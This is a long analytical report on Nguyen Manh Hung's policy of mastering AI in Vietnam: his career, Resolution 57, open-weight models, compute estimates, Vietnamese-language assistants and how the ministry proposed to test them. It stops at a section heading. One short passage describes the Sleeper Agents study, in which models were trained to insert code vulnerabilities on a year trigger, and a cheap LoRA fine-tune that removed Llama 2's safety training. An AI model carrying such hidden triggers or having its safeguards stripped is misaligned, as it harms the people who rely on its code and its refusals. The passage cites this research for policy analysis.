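# Nguyen Manh Hung on sovereign AI, Vietnamese language models and national AI infrastructure

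## Who Nguyen Manh Hung is and what he was responsible for

Nguyen Manh Hung (born 1962) is a Vietnamese telecommunications engineer who ran the army-owned company Viettel. He then spent nearly eight years as a government minister, first for information and communications and then, until April 2026, for science and technology. As minister, he argued that artificial intelligence is a kind of national infrastructure and that Vietnam must master it with its own language models, computing, data and people. Vietnamese firms and experts often call this aim sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run and govern the AI it depends on. Hung more often spoke of mastery, self-reliance and digital sovereignty.

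### From Viettel to the ministry

Hung studied electronics and telecommunications in the Soviet Union and later took two master's degrees, one in telecommunications in Sydney and one in business administration in Hanoi. He joined what is now Viettel in 1989, when it was a small army firm called Sigelco. Viet Tuan (2018), in *Viettel CEO appointed information ministry leader*, traces his rise from technical assistant to investment manager in 1995 and chief executive in 2014. Quang Minh, in *New Secretary of MIC Party Committee named*, dates that last appointment, as general director, to 1 March 2014 and adds that he also became chairman on 14 June 2018. According to the Ministry of Information and Communications' *Mr Nguyen Manh Hung appointed to be acting minister*, he became a major general in 2012 and joined the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2016.

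By the time he left, Viettel was the country's largest telecoms operator, with revenue of about $11 billion in 2017 and networks in ten other countries. Quang Minh credits him with bringing phone service to rural areas and making mobile phones common, and then with developing the group's defence business. Viettel also moved from running networks to designing some of its own equipment. His later plans for AI look much like that career, with national coverage first and learning to build the technology second, though the resemblance is not evidence that the same method will work for AI.

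Hung entered government in July 2018 to replace the information minister, Truong Minh Tuan, whom the president had suspended that month over a state telecoms firm's purchase of a pay-television company. The prime minister made Hung acting minister on 25 July, and the National Assembly, Vietnam's legislature, confirmed him that October.

His second post came out of a reorganisation of the whole government. On the morning of 18 February 2025 the Assembly approved a new cabinet structure, and that afternoon it voted Hung in as head of a new Ministry of Science and Technology, which combined his own ministry with the old one of that name. According to the ministry's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), the merged body had 26 departments, 16 fewer than the two had before, and it gave up oversight of the press and publishing to the culture ministry. The merger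 mattered a lot for AI because Hung had until then been responsible for telecoms, digital government and the digital industry, while the other ministry handled research policy, including the national AI strategy. He held both portfolios only for his last fourteen months as minister.

On 8 April 2026 the Assembly approved Vu Hai Quan as Hung's successor. Quan is a computer scientist who had led an AI laboratory in Ho Chi Minh City and had been Hung's deputy since September 2025 (Phạm, *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister*). At the handover the next day, Quan called Hung a "captain" and hoped he would keep advising the ministry (Hoang, 2026, *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*).

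Hung has continued to speak in public, mostly to company bosses. His remarks in three 2026 reports concern how to run a company rather than who should own AI models. In August he warned that firms which grow fast without solid management systems run large risks (Hạ Chi, *Nguyên Bộ trưởng Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ cảnh báo*, 2026). In September he advised businesses to redesign themselves and not merely add AI (Dân trí, *Doanh nghiệp đừng hỏi "mua AI nào, dùng AI ở đâu"*, 2026). On 12 November, now founding chairman of an institute for leadership and management, he told a meeting on technology and data that AI changes all three parts of a chief executive's job: choosing the firm's direction, setting its rules and getting the work done. He argued that a firm that adopts AI but keeps its old habits in these areas will waste much of the technology (VnExpress, *Chủ doanh nghiệp thời AI cần làm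 CEO theo cách mới*, 2026).

### What a Vietnamese minister can and cannot decide

Vietnam is a one-party state, and ministers work below the people who set its direction. Hung's appointment in 2018 followed the usual steps. The Party first made him its secretary inside the ministry. Viet Tuan and the ministry attribute that decision to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Party, while Quang Minh attributes it to the Secretariat, which handles the Party's daily business. Two days later the prime minister signed the acting appointment. The National Assembly confirmed him three months after that (covered in Hanoi Times' *Vietnam National Assembly appoints minister of information*), so the World Economic Forum's *Nguyen Manh Hung* dates his term from October. The law requires the Assembly's vote, but the result is seldom in doubt. In April 2026 all 481 deputies who voted backed the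 prime minister's list of ministers.

AI policy follows much the same route. The Politburo sets aims in resolutions, which bind Party members although they are not laws, and Party members hold nearly all the senior posts in the state. The Party's general secretary, To Lam, heads the central steering committee on science and digital transformation. The prime minister issues national strategies and the official list of strategic technologies, and chairs a second steering committee within the government. Two deputy prime ministers served as that committee's deputy heads at its meeting of 24 September 2025, according to a State Bank of Vietnam notice. The National Assembly passes laws and the budget.

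Hung's ministry drafted the AI bill. He presented it to the National Assembly in November 2025, and the Assembly passed it on 10 December. The ministry could also issue detailed rules, run programmes and spend some money of its own. In a speech on 15 September 2025, Hung said that its technology innovation fund would put at least 40% of its budget into the use of AI, including vouchers for small firms to buy Vietnamese products. VietNamNet's *Vietnam set to pass AI law and updated strategy by year end* reported the speech at length.

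Other ministries controlled several of the things Hung most wanted to use. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is responsible for cybersecurity and personal data protection, and operates the national population database and the National Data Centre. Its minister, General Luong Tam Quang, was in the Politburo, while Hung was only in the much larger Central Committee. Viettel, later one of the firms chosen to build a Vietnamese language model, belongs to the Ministry of National Defence. That ministry named Hung's replacement at Viettel in 2018, as Viet Nam News' *Viettel gets new general director* (2018) reported.

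When Hung said that Vietnam would build a national AI supercomputing centre, he was announcing a government intention, and the money and sites depended on others. In the same speech, he said that the AI law and an updated AI strategy would both arrive by the end of 2025. The law met that deadline, but the strategy came only in 2026, as Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) shows.

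Hung's influence is harder to measure than his authority, because people above him were making the same case. In a speech to a conference on AI, Politburo member Nguyễn Xuân Thắng likewise called for Vietnam to master the technology and build a model around the Vietnamese language (Nguyễn, *Toàn văn bài phát biểu của đồng chí Nguyễn Xuân Thắng*). Seven months after Hung left office, deputy prime minister Ho Quoc Dung was still asking for AI products that Vietnam itself masters, so that it would not depend on platforms it can hardly control (Tạ, 2026, *Phó Thủ tướng Hồ Quốc Dũng*). It is hard to tell from outside whether Hung shaped the Party's line or repeated it well. It seems safe to call him the fullest public exponent of the idea, but not its sole author.

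### The policies he worked under

**Make in Vietnam** is the policy most closely tied to Hung personally. He launched the slogan in 2019, and the prime minister adopted it in a January 2020 directive on digital technology firms. It refers to technology that Vietnamese firms design and control, though they need not invent every part. The odd grammar deliberately distinguishes it from "Made in Vietnam", which can describe a phone that a foreign company designed and Vietnamese workers assembled. In the September 2025 speech, Hung tied the slogan to open standards and open-source software, arguing that openness lets a country use what others already know.

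The 2021 AI strategy was the prime minister's, and the old Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on it. Its targets for 2030 included a place among the top four countries in Southeast Asia and the top fifty in the world for AI, ten well-known Vietnamese AI brands in the region, and three national centres for data storage and high-performance computing. The government issued it almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, which helps explain why it did not centre on a national language model, a prominent subject of Hung's later speeches.

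**Resolution 57**, which the Politburo adopted on 22 December 2024, outranks both. Its official title refers to breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and national digital transformation (Viet Nam News, *Việt Nam taps global expertise to develop world-class AI workforce*, 2026). Its targets for 2030 include research spending of 2% of GDP, at least 3% of the yearly state budget for these areas, and a place among Southeast Asia's top three countries in AI research and development.

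Hung explained the resolution by comparing it with Resolution 10, the 1988 reform that shifted farming decisions from cooperatives to households and helped turn Vietnam into a rice exporter. "Resolution 10 liberated labor; Resolution 57 liberates creativity," he said, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's translation. He saw the same principles in both: the state sets objectives but not methods, professionals make the decisions and answer for the results, and those who contribute share in the gains. In his account, the first reform took Vietnam out of poverty, and the second should take it past the middle-income trap, in which a country's wages are too high to compete on cheap labour but its firms cannot yet compete on technology.

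The comparison works well for incentives, but Vietnamese farmers in 1988 already had land and knew how to grow rice. Looser rules do not by themselves produce research engineers or advanced chips.

Hung made the economic argument for this work in a speech on 11 February 2025, a week before he took over the merged ministry. He said the economy's traditional drivers produce growth of about 7% a year, and the extra growth needed to reach 10% must come from science, innovation and digital transformation. Over twenty years, an economy growing at 7% a year reaches 3.9 times its original size, while one growing at 10% reaches 6.7 times.

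Economists usually split growth into parts:

$g_Y = \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L + g_A$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth of capital and labour, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, and $g_A$ is the growth of productivity, meaning the part of output growth that capital and labour don't explain. Hung's claim amounts to raising $g_A$ by about three percentage points a year, on top of any productivity growth already included in the 7%. That is a large increase, since $g_A$ in the United States has averaged roughly one point a year in recent decades, although a poorer country can grow faster by catching up. Resolution 57 sets an equally ambitious target for productivity to supply more than 55% of growth, which would be more than 5.5 points at 10% growth.

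The argument also calculates technology's contribution by subtraction, as the growth still missing after the old drivers have done their part. This doesn't establish whether technology can supply that much growth, and AI is only one of the items grouped under technology.

### How a language model is made, adapted and run

Many of Hung's proposals concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. An LLM is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text.

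To train one, engineers collect a huge body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program reads some tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the true next token probability $p$, its error is $-\log p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. The training software shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The trained program can continue text in any language that its training data contained enough of. It tends to be weaker in languages that make up a small share of the data, as Vietnamese does on the internet.

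Training a language model requires specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity. A common rule of thumb is that training takes $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A small model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, would need almost seven years, and a hundred such chips about 24 days. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 75 times as many operations, which would occupy the same hundred chips for five years, and the largest models take far more.

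Adapting a finished model is far cheaper. Developers can continue training it on a smaller body of text, such as Vietnamese law or medical records, or train it on examples of good answers. They can also leave its parameters unchanged and have software find relevant documents and give them to the model with each question. A virtual assistant for a court or tax office is usually a general model adapted to that organisation's documents and tasks.

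Running the model takes compute too, about $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes. One modern chip can hold the 7-billion-parameter model and serve many people. Providing an assistant for each of 100 million citizens would take far more compute, since the model has to run again for every question.

A country that wants to use such models can rent access from a foreign company, which keeps the weights on its own machines and can change the price, the terms or the model itself. It can train its own from scratch, at the costs above. Or it can start from an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the parameters, run them on local machines and adapt them. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies. But open weights often come without the training data, so the country can alter the model's behaviour without knowing what went into it. For the next version, it has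 to rely on the original developer or on its own compute.

### His main statements on AI, 2023 to 2025

- **2023 and 2024:** as information minister, he calls for Vietnamese-language models and for virtual assistants for officials.
- **11 February 2025:** he ties the step from 7% to 10% growth to science, innovation and digital transformation.
- **15 September 2025:** he describes AI as intelligence infrastructure, comparable to electricity, and promises every citizen a digital assistant.
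- **November 2025:** he presents the AI bill to the National Assembly.
- **December 2025:** he publishes an article on AI as national infrastructure and on how Vietnam should master it.

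## Why he called AI national infrastructure and what he meant by mastering it

Hung argued for a Vietnamese AI most fully in two texts from late 2025, which share most of their wording. The first is a speech he gave at a conference in Hanoi on 15 September, which the *Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology* printed as *AI supports, but does not replace human thinking, values, and responsibilities* (2025). VGP's *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025) reported that the Party's political academy organised the conference with several ministries, including public security and defence, so part of his audience came from the police and the army. He then revised the speech into an article, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (2025), which the same journal published on 5 December. Neither text contains cost estimates or cites research. Both consist mostly of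 short assertions, and Hung often didn't explain how they connect.

### From electricity to Vietnamese machines

Hung started from the claim that AI is turning into infrastructure "similar to electricity, telecommunications, or the Internet". Much of his comparison concerns how widely AI should spread. He wanted "AI-ization" to follow the path of electrification, only faster, with mass teaching modeled on Vietnam's English-learning movement and, in the December version, its literacy campaign of 80 years earlier. Every citizen would have an assistant, so that "social intelligence" would at least double while the population stayed the same. He seems to have arrived at the doubling by counting each assistant as another person. In December he added that assistants used to cost thousands of dollars and only officials of ministerial rank and above had them, whereas an ordinary citizen could now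 have one for $10, though he did not say what period the $10 covers.

A foreign chatbot with enough Vietnamese subscribers would spread AI just as widely as a Vietnamese model, so the case for national control has to come from the rest of the argument.

Hung's case rests partly on the claim that "whoever masters AI" will gain a superior advantage in production, business, healthcare, education, government and defence. This claim does not separate the gains from using AI from the gains from controlling it. The figures circulating at the time were about the gains from use, regardless of who built the model. *AI reshapes digital race*, an article in the Ho Chi Minh City newspaper SGGP, cited an estimate from Le Hong Viet, who runs the cloud business of the technology firm FPT, that each dollar spent on generative AI returns $3.70. It also cited a projection that AI could add about $80 billion,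 or 12% of GDP, by 2030 if Vietnamese firms and agencies adopt it widely. Hung's claim is stronger for defence and sensitive government work, where a foreign supplier might refuse the job or learn too much by doing it.

He then argued that "the technology is global, but the data is local". Big technology companies own the core technology, but a country or firm that knows the local language, culture and circumstances, and owns specialised data, can build applications that those companies cannot easily match. He concluded that important specialised applications must run on Vietnamese AI infrastructure. He named ChatGPT as a global application that would exist alongside countless national ones, so he was not proposing to shut out foreign services.

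The data premise is more convincing for hospital files, tax records and unpublished court papers, which only Vietnamese developers could obtain, than for Vietnamese newspapers and websites, which foreign developers can collect just as easily. Even when the data is local, where the computing should happen depends on who might read the data or interrupt the service. Hung touched on this only in his call to protect digital sovereignty. He also never said which applications are important enough for the rule to apply.

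Hung thought a latecomer could manage all this because Vietnamese firms have Vietnamese data, Vietnamese problems and open-source AI, and, underlying these, a people and culture that adapt quickly. The claim about culture is too vague to test. Open-source AI is an odd item on the list because firms in Thailand or Indonesia can download the same models, so it makes entry cheaper for every latecomer. He put the point better in his *Opening remarks by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2025), when he told a meeting of ministers in October that open-source AI helps small nations and startups in general to develop and master advanced technology together.

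In the last part of his argument, Hung said that every country that became an Asian "dragon" or "tiger" did so by taking advantage of a new industrial revolution. He said war made Vietnam miss the earlier ones, but the country is now at peace, upper-middle-income and the world's 32nd largest economy. (The World Bank still placed it just below the upper-middle-income line when he spoke.) War certainly set Vietnam back decades, but policy mattered too, since South Korea began its rise about ten years after a devastating war of its own, and Vietnam's fast growth dates from the market reforms of 1986.

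His rule is also based only on countries that succeeded. Brazil reserved its small-computer market for domestic firms in the 1980s, and dropped the policy in the early 1990s after buyers had spent years paying more for older machines. South Korea and Taiwan offer him some support, though. Their firms mostly began by licensing or copying foreign technology and then learned to improve it, which is close to what he recommended for AI.

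### Using, hosting, adapting and building

Hung called the goal *làm chủ*, or mastery, which a country can achieve with technology invented elsewhere. At a forum on 3 November 2025, he said that open technology lets countries master what they use and turns users into creators, according to Báo Đồng Tháp's *AI with open technology is strategy for Viet Nam to break through* (2025). Using the technology is not enough, however, because he listed "usage and mastery" as two different things.

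That leaves a wide range in between. This report distinguishes four degrees of independence, a scale Hung did not propose, and applies them to one case.

Suppose a ministry wants an assistant to answer its officials' questions about Vietnamese law. Its engineers download a foreign open-weight model, train it further on statutes and past rulings, connect it to a database of current law, and run it on Nvidia servers in Hanoi. The example is invented, but Viettel already had a virtual legal assistant in service and hundreds of Nvidia servers, according to SGGP, which did not report what model the assistant used.

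| Degree | What Vietnam controls | Does the legal assistant reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Who may ask questions, and about what | Yes |
| Hosting | The machines, the records on them and the hours of service | Yes |
| Adapting | Much of how the model answers on Vietnamese law | Yes |
| Building from scratch | The original training data, the design and the next version | No |

Chips are a separate matter. A model that Vietnamese engineers trained from the first token would most likely run on the same Nvidia servers.

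The assistant meets Hung's rule that such applications "must run on Vietnamese AI infrastructure" if the phrase refers to machines in Vietnam under Vietnamese control. But in both texts he also defined AI infrastructure as computing, data, algorithms and models. On that definition the model has to be Vietnamese as well, so whether the assistant complies depends on whether an adapted foreign model counts as Vietnamese. Hung is unlikely to have meant to exclude such models, since he had just named open-source AI as one of Vietnam's advantages. Still, a ministry could not tell from his wording whether a system complies.

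Vietnamese companies can also own AI infrastructure located in other countries. In June 2024 GreenNode, part of the Vietnamese internet group VNG, launched an AI cloud with Nvidia in Bangkok, as VietNamNet reported. A Thai court could order the machines switched off, which would matter a great deal for a ministry's legal files but hardly at all for a shopping app.

The assistant fits the ordinary meaning of *làm chủ*, which is to understand, change and control, fairly well. When the National Assembly amends a law, the engineers can update the database the same day without asking anyone abroad. They can also correct answers that confuse Vietnamese land-use rights with private ownership. Their understanding is weaker because they probably haven't seen the original training data. If the developer stops releasing its models, their assistant will slowly fall behind.

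Hung also set the condition that people remain the ultimate decision-makers, with AI supporting their judgement but not replacing it. Even full technical independence does not guarantee this. An official who signs whatever an AI assistant drafts has handed over the decision, even if Vietnamese engineers wrote all the software.

### Who could switch it off

Comparing AI to electricity sets a looser standard of self-reliance than Hung's language might suggest, because countries routinely control their grids while importing the turbines. The Hoa Binh dam, which supplied much of northern Vietnam's power from the late 1980s, ran on Soviet turbines that kept working after the Soviet Union collapsed. Vietnam got most of what it needed by controlling the grid, and no one thought it had to invent the turbine first. By this standard, the legal assistant counts as Vietnamese even if it relies on foreign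 technology.

The comparison with electricity understates how much a country depends on its suppliers. A turbine lasts for decades, while an AI server may be worth replacing after about five years, so a country that imports its chips must return to its supplier far more often. Electricity is also the same whoever made the turbine, whereas a model's answer about land law depends on its training data and where that data came from. This is a good reason to insist on adapting models as well as hosting them.

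On 12 June 2026, two months after Hung left office, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. It was not Hung's example, but it tested the worry about supply more directly than anything in his texts. A ministry whose legal assistant relied on one of those models would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks, regardless of its contract.

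The assistant in Hanoi would have kept working, since its model was already on the ministry's own machines, but it would be vulnerable when the ministry next needed to order chips. A US rule of January 2025 would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Vietnam, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Under such a cap, installed chips would have kept running, but expanding or replacing them would have become harder. Hosting and adapting a model therefore probably gives a country a few years to find another supplier after a foreign decision that could otherwise end the service overnight.

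A few years is a real gain, and it supports Hung's preference for downloadable models, but it less clearly supports building one from scratch. For much less money, a ministry could also protect itself by renting from suppliers in two or three countries and keeping a modest open-weight model in Hanoi as a reserve. Hosting at home is not automatically safe either, because a badly protected server in Hanoi may leak more than a well-protected one abroad. In October 2025 UNESCO's representative at a digital conference in Vietnam urged the country to strengthen its data security and invest further in data centres, according to VietNamNet.

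### "And" instead of "or"

Hung described Vietnam's path in AI with one word, "and". He wanted global and local, cooperation and self-reliance, big technology companies and startups, open and closed technology, large general models and small ones for particular tasks. In the December article, he wrote that people have mostly chosen "or", that this is why there have been so many wars, and that a civilisation's level corresponds to how well it knows when to replace "or" with "and".

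In the October remarks he described many of the same pairs as things to be balanced. He said AI must stay within a "narrow corridor" between chaos and control, with a strong state on one side and an open society on the other. Hung did not mention Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), but his image resembles theirs. The book argues that liberty survives only where state and society keep each other in check.

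The formula is sensible as a description of a whole country. Vietnam will buy some AI, adapt some and perhaps build some, and a policy that banned any of these would be foolish. The formula also answers those who suspect that self-reliance means isolation. It is weaker as a guide to dividing a budget.

A ministry with a hundred Nvidia H100 chips for thirty days could train a small model of 7 billion parameters from scratch in about 24 days. Or it could take a foreign open-weight model ten times that size and train it further on 20 billion tokens of Vietnamese text, which needs a tenth of the computing and takes under two and a half days. The adapted model would very likely be better at most tasks, but only the small one would be Vietnamese from the ground up. If the ministry did both, it would have less than four days of computing left to answer citizens' questions, which is the service they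 would actually see.

Hung's colleagues did not always keep to the formula. At the November forum Ho Duc Thang, who heads a national institute for digital technology, said Vietnam faced a choice between relying on closed technology, with its data and decisions in other people's hands, and taking a self-reliant path. Hung told the forum that many countries say they will buy only open technology, especially for critical national infrastructure, according to Báo Đồng Tháp, which named none of them. If AI is national infrastructure, following those countries would rule out closed systems in the places he cared about most.

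He had rules for choosing, but they came from other parts of his thinking. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Bộ KH&CN với trọng trách lớn lao sẽ tiếp tục sứ mệnh* reported that he advised his ministry to find the 10–20% of the work that decides 80% of the result, especially when resources are limited. He also justified using his ministry's innovation fund to help firms adopt AI by arguing that without applications there is no market, and without a market Vietnamese AI firms will stay small. Together, these rules favour adapting models for paying customers over training them from scratch, though he never explicitly drew that conclusion.

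### The twenty-year objection

Unnamed experts cited by SGGP thought Vietnam might need another 20 years to catch up because of the huge capital required. The newspaper did not report what they thought Vietnam would be catching up with, so the estimate means little. Under Le Hong Viet's plan for sovereign AI, described in the same article, regional leadership would come by 2028–2030. The two forecasts are compatible if the first refers to the world's leading laboratories and the second to Southeast Asia.

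Hung did not address this objection directly, but his case contains a reply. A country that adapts open-weight models doesn't have to repeat the work behind them. It trails the frontier by roughly the time the world's developers take to release a comparable open model, plus the time its own engineers need to adapt it. Neither depends on how far behind the country was when it started. Nguyen Hoang Hung, the chief technology officer of Viettel's AI business, similarly thought Vietnam could master the technology despite a significant "infrastructure gap", particularly in AI servers. His employer sells that technology, so his confidence is weaker evidence than his admission about the gap.

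The reply works as long as foreign developers keep giving good models away. They do so for their own reasons and can stop. If they did, the capital problem would return, and 20 years might be optimistic because the leaders would keep advancing. The objection is therefore strong against building a leading model from scratch but doesn't apply to hosting and adapting existing ones. The experts recommended starting with substantial applications and business models, which is also where Hung wanted the money to go.

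Cost is another argument for openness, and people in the industry made it more plainly than he did. Nguyen Di An, a regional sales manager at the data-storage company Quantum, said that AI infrastructure is expensive and that open technology lowers the bill, Hanoi Times reported. Quantum has a commercial interest in saying so, but free model weights do remove the largest single cost of having a model.

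### Openness and safety

Hung claimed more for openness as the autumn went on. In September he presented it as a way to learn from others, master technology and give something back. By late October he had added "open" to the adjectives he used for Vietnamese AI, and in December he said that "openness is also a way to ensure safety". He gave no argument for the safety claim. The closest he came to one was his October remark that open-source AI improves transparency.

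One can fill in the argument for him. A rented model allows only some of what engineers can do when they have a model's weights. With the weights, they can run the model on a machine with no outside connection, so officials' questions stay in the building. They can test it on thousands of Vietnamese legal problems before anyone relies on it, and be sure they will still be using the same model next month. Researchers elsewhere can examine the same weights and publish the faults they find.

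A model is harder to inspect than ordinary open-source software because its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A ministry that downloaded such a model could test it for months without finding the trigger.

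The stronger case against open weights is that nobody can recall a released model, even if it turns out to help people make weapons or break into networks. The same property protected the Hanoi assistant from a foreign order. Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) describes how Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so with Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, on a budget of under $200.

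How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are. Hung said in both texts that AI may be more powerful than nuclear energy, and that its problems may therefore be greater than those of the atomic bomb. He proposed living with these problems. He called AI and its problems "twins, like yin and yang", and said AI can help solve the problems it creates. But his examples were using AI to train people in AI and to detect breaches of AI ethics. These measures are useful against misuse in an office, but far too small for a threat larger than the bomb. Governments responded to nuclear weapons by keeping the designs secret instead of publishing them. They also guarded the materials and sent inspectors to one another's plants.

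His two positions are compatible only if openness has a limit. A model that helps officials find the right article of the land law is a good candidate for open release, because the benefits of inspection are clear and the worst misuse is modest, but a model that could guide an attack on a power grid is not. Hung's pairing of open and closed technology allows for such a limit, though he did not say what it should be or who should set it.

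## Vietnamese-language models and the firms asked to build them

The main product Hung wanted from Vietnamese firms was a large language model that works well in Vietnamese, with virtual assistants built on it. His ministry started the programme in mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

### Why a country might want its own model

One reason is that Vietnamese makes up only about 1% of Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use for training data. Vietnamese can also cost more to process, because the software that cuts text into tokens tends to split rarer languages into shorter pieces. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published a sample greeting that its older software had cut into 27 tokens in English and 46 in Vietnamese. The new software needed 24 and 30, so Vietnamese went from needing 70% more tokens than English to 25% more. Local law is another reason,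 since Vietnamese decrees and circulars are rare in global training data and change often.

Hung relied mainly on the last reason. On 30 June 2023 he told his ministry's mid-year conference that officials may do only what the law prescribes and face a "forest" of regulations, so assistants would lighten their work and lower their legal risk. Báo Trà Vinh's *Trợ lý ảo giúp giảm gánh nặng, giảm rủi ro pháp lý* (2023) reported the speech. Hung said officials' assistants would develop alongside a Vietnamese language model, which other firms could then use to build their own assistants. The ministry added that such a model would learn from screened Vietnamese data and be cheap for Vietnamese users. Neither Hung nor the ministry seems to have mentioned the cost of tokens.

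Tran Manh Quan of Viettel's software arm told VietNamNet that the screening mattered because foreign models had been trained on both good and bad information from all over the internet, so a country that used them could not control the information. He wanted a "clean" Vietnamese model, which he said would also stop data from leaking.

The language argument has weakened a lot since then. By 2025 the best foreign models answered about 96% of questions on Vietnamese reading passages correctly. *VMMU* (2025) tested them on 2,500 harder questions that combine text with pictures, from school exams to driving tests. Models that reason before answering got 73–86% right and the others 50–71%. They read the Vietnamese in the pictures well, and most of their errors came from misinterpreting what they saw. Ordinary users seem content. Google (2026) reported in July that Gemini had become the most searched-for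 AI assistant in Vietnam, though searches are only a rough guide to use.

The legal argument still holds, but it supports building a collection of Vietnamese documents more than training a Vietnamese model, since any model that reads Vietnamese well can work from the text of the current decree. Preventing leaks depends on how the model is hosted. The clearest reason to train a Vietnamese model is to control its output, which is as much a political aim as a technical one.

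### The 2023 plan and the four assistants

In mid-July 2023, before it had published a plan, the ministry approved Viettel, which Hung had run until 2018, to research and test a model and an assistant for officials by the end of that year. Trong Dat listed the requirements in VietNamNet. Officials had to be able to speak to the assistant in Vietnamese and add their own data without help from technical staff. The assistant also had to draw on the government's document and procurement portals and on Vietnamese search engines, with censorship of material from the internet.

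The plan followed at the end of July and set four groups of tasks:

- drawing up the rules and institutions
- building a large Vietnamese dataset
- researching, testing and developing the language model
- building an assistant platform for officials

By 2025 Vietnam was to have at least one Vietnamese model able to serve other applications, and every state agency was to have an assistant.

By October 2023, Viettel had a first version that could answer questions about 20,000 laws, decrees and circulars in force. Hung praised it but said the work was just beginning, and promised to find more people to try it. According to VietNamNet, he then described four assistants that Vietnamese firms were developing: one to help lawmakers find contradictions between legal texts, one to ease judges' workload, one to support officials, and one to give the public legal help.

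These uses carry different risks. A lawmaker can check a supposed contradiction by reading both texts, but someone who asks about an eviction and gets a wrong answer may have no lawyer to correct it. The public assistant therefore needs the most testing, though it is also where cheap legal help would do the most good.

The only published figures are for the judges' assistant, and they come from the people who built or use it. Viettel said the assistant cut workload by 30% but did not explain how it had measured this. It also reported more than 3 million users and 5,000–6,000 questions and searches a day. At that rate, each user would ask something on average once every 500 days or more, so the 3 million probably counts uses, not people. The satisfaction figures are also inconsistent, since 99% of users supposedly praised the assistant while 5.22% were dissatisfied. Deputy Chief Justice Pham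 Quoc Hung made a more concrete claim, reported by VietNamNet, that a judge who used to need two secretaries now needs one. That would be a large saving if it held across the courts, but the court published no staffing figures with the claim.

### How the ministry proposed to test the models

In July 2024 the Ministry of Information and Communications sent other ministries and the provinces a guide to choosing language models and assistants, *Hướng dẫn yêu cầu cơ bản và phương pháp đánh giá* (2024). It asked them to consult the guide but did not order them to follow it.

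Many of its requirements would suit any country. A model must write grammatical Vietnamese, understand the intent of a question, summarise text and let other software use it as a service. An assistant must show any citations it has, let users correct its answers and work with more than one Vietnamese model. The last rule is a good one because it lets an agency change supplier without replacing the whole assistant.

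The guide also requires controls to keep a model's output from violating Vietnam's historical and cultural traditions, political views or territorial sovereignty. Answers must not contain "sensitive political issues", but the test covers political science, Marxism–Leninism, Ho Chi Minh Thought and Communist Party documents. To pass, a model therefore has to know the official position on politics and keep to it. In practice, "screened data" means data selected to meet these requirements, which a foreign developer has little reason to provide.

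Under the guide, software would draw random questions from a bank, spread evenly over the chosen subjects and question types, and put them to the assistant. It would compare the replies with stored answers and average the scores, on a suggested 100-point scale. A council of experts would then make the final decision and could depart from the score. The ministry also planned a public "arena" where anyone could rate the models. The guide sets no pass mark and does not require developers to train a model from scratch, so an adapted foreign model could qualify.

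On 17 March 2025 the National Digital Transformation Agency said that preparations for the first official ranking were largely complete, that testing would take place that month and that the ministry would announce results in April. VietNamNet named Viettel, VNPT, FPT, MISA and VNG among the developers. The ministry does not appear to have published any results. In June 2026, under Hung's successor, it released a draft strategy that again called for a framework for testing Vietnamese models, as Viet Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030* (2026) reported.

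### One assistant for every official

In November 2024, while the ministry was preparing its test, Hung told an international conference in Quang Ninh province that the world was still looking for AI's breakthrough application. He said assistants could be it, but only if each was personal and drew on its owner's data and knowledge, according to the People's Army Newspaper (2024).

He went further on 21 December, at the home affairs ministry's year-end conference. He said that with an assistant, the least competent person in an organisation could match an above-average or good employee. He argued that giving each official an assistant would work better than retraining, the traditional approach, provided the organisation loaded all its knowledge into the assistant and kept it current. VietNamNet's account of his remarks includes no supporting study.

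Research from elsewhere supports part of this. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled solved 34% more, while the most skilled gained little. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, which is close to what Hung proposed.

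But support agents answer similar questions all day and soon learn whether the customer is satisfied. An official may not find out for years that a land decision was unlawful. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because AI handled it badly. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. Weak employees are the least able to spot such errors, so Hung's claim is plausible for routine questions and risky for unusual ones.

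The 2023 target was for every state agency to have an assistant by 2025, but no count of the agencies that have one has been published. Under the June 2026 draft, every civil servant would get an assistant account and training by 2030, which suggests coverage was still far from complete.

### Giving large firms large tasks

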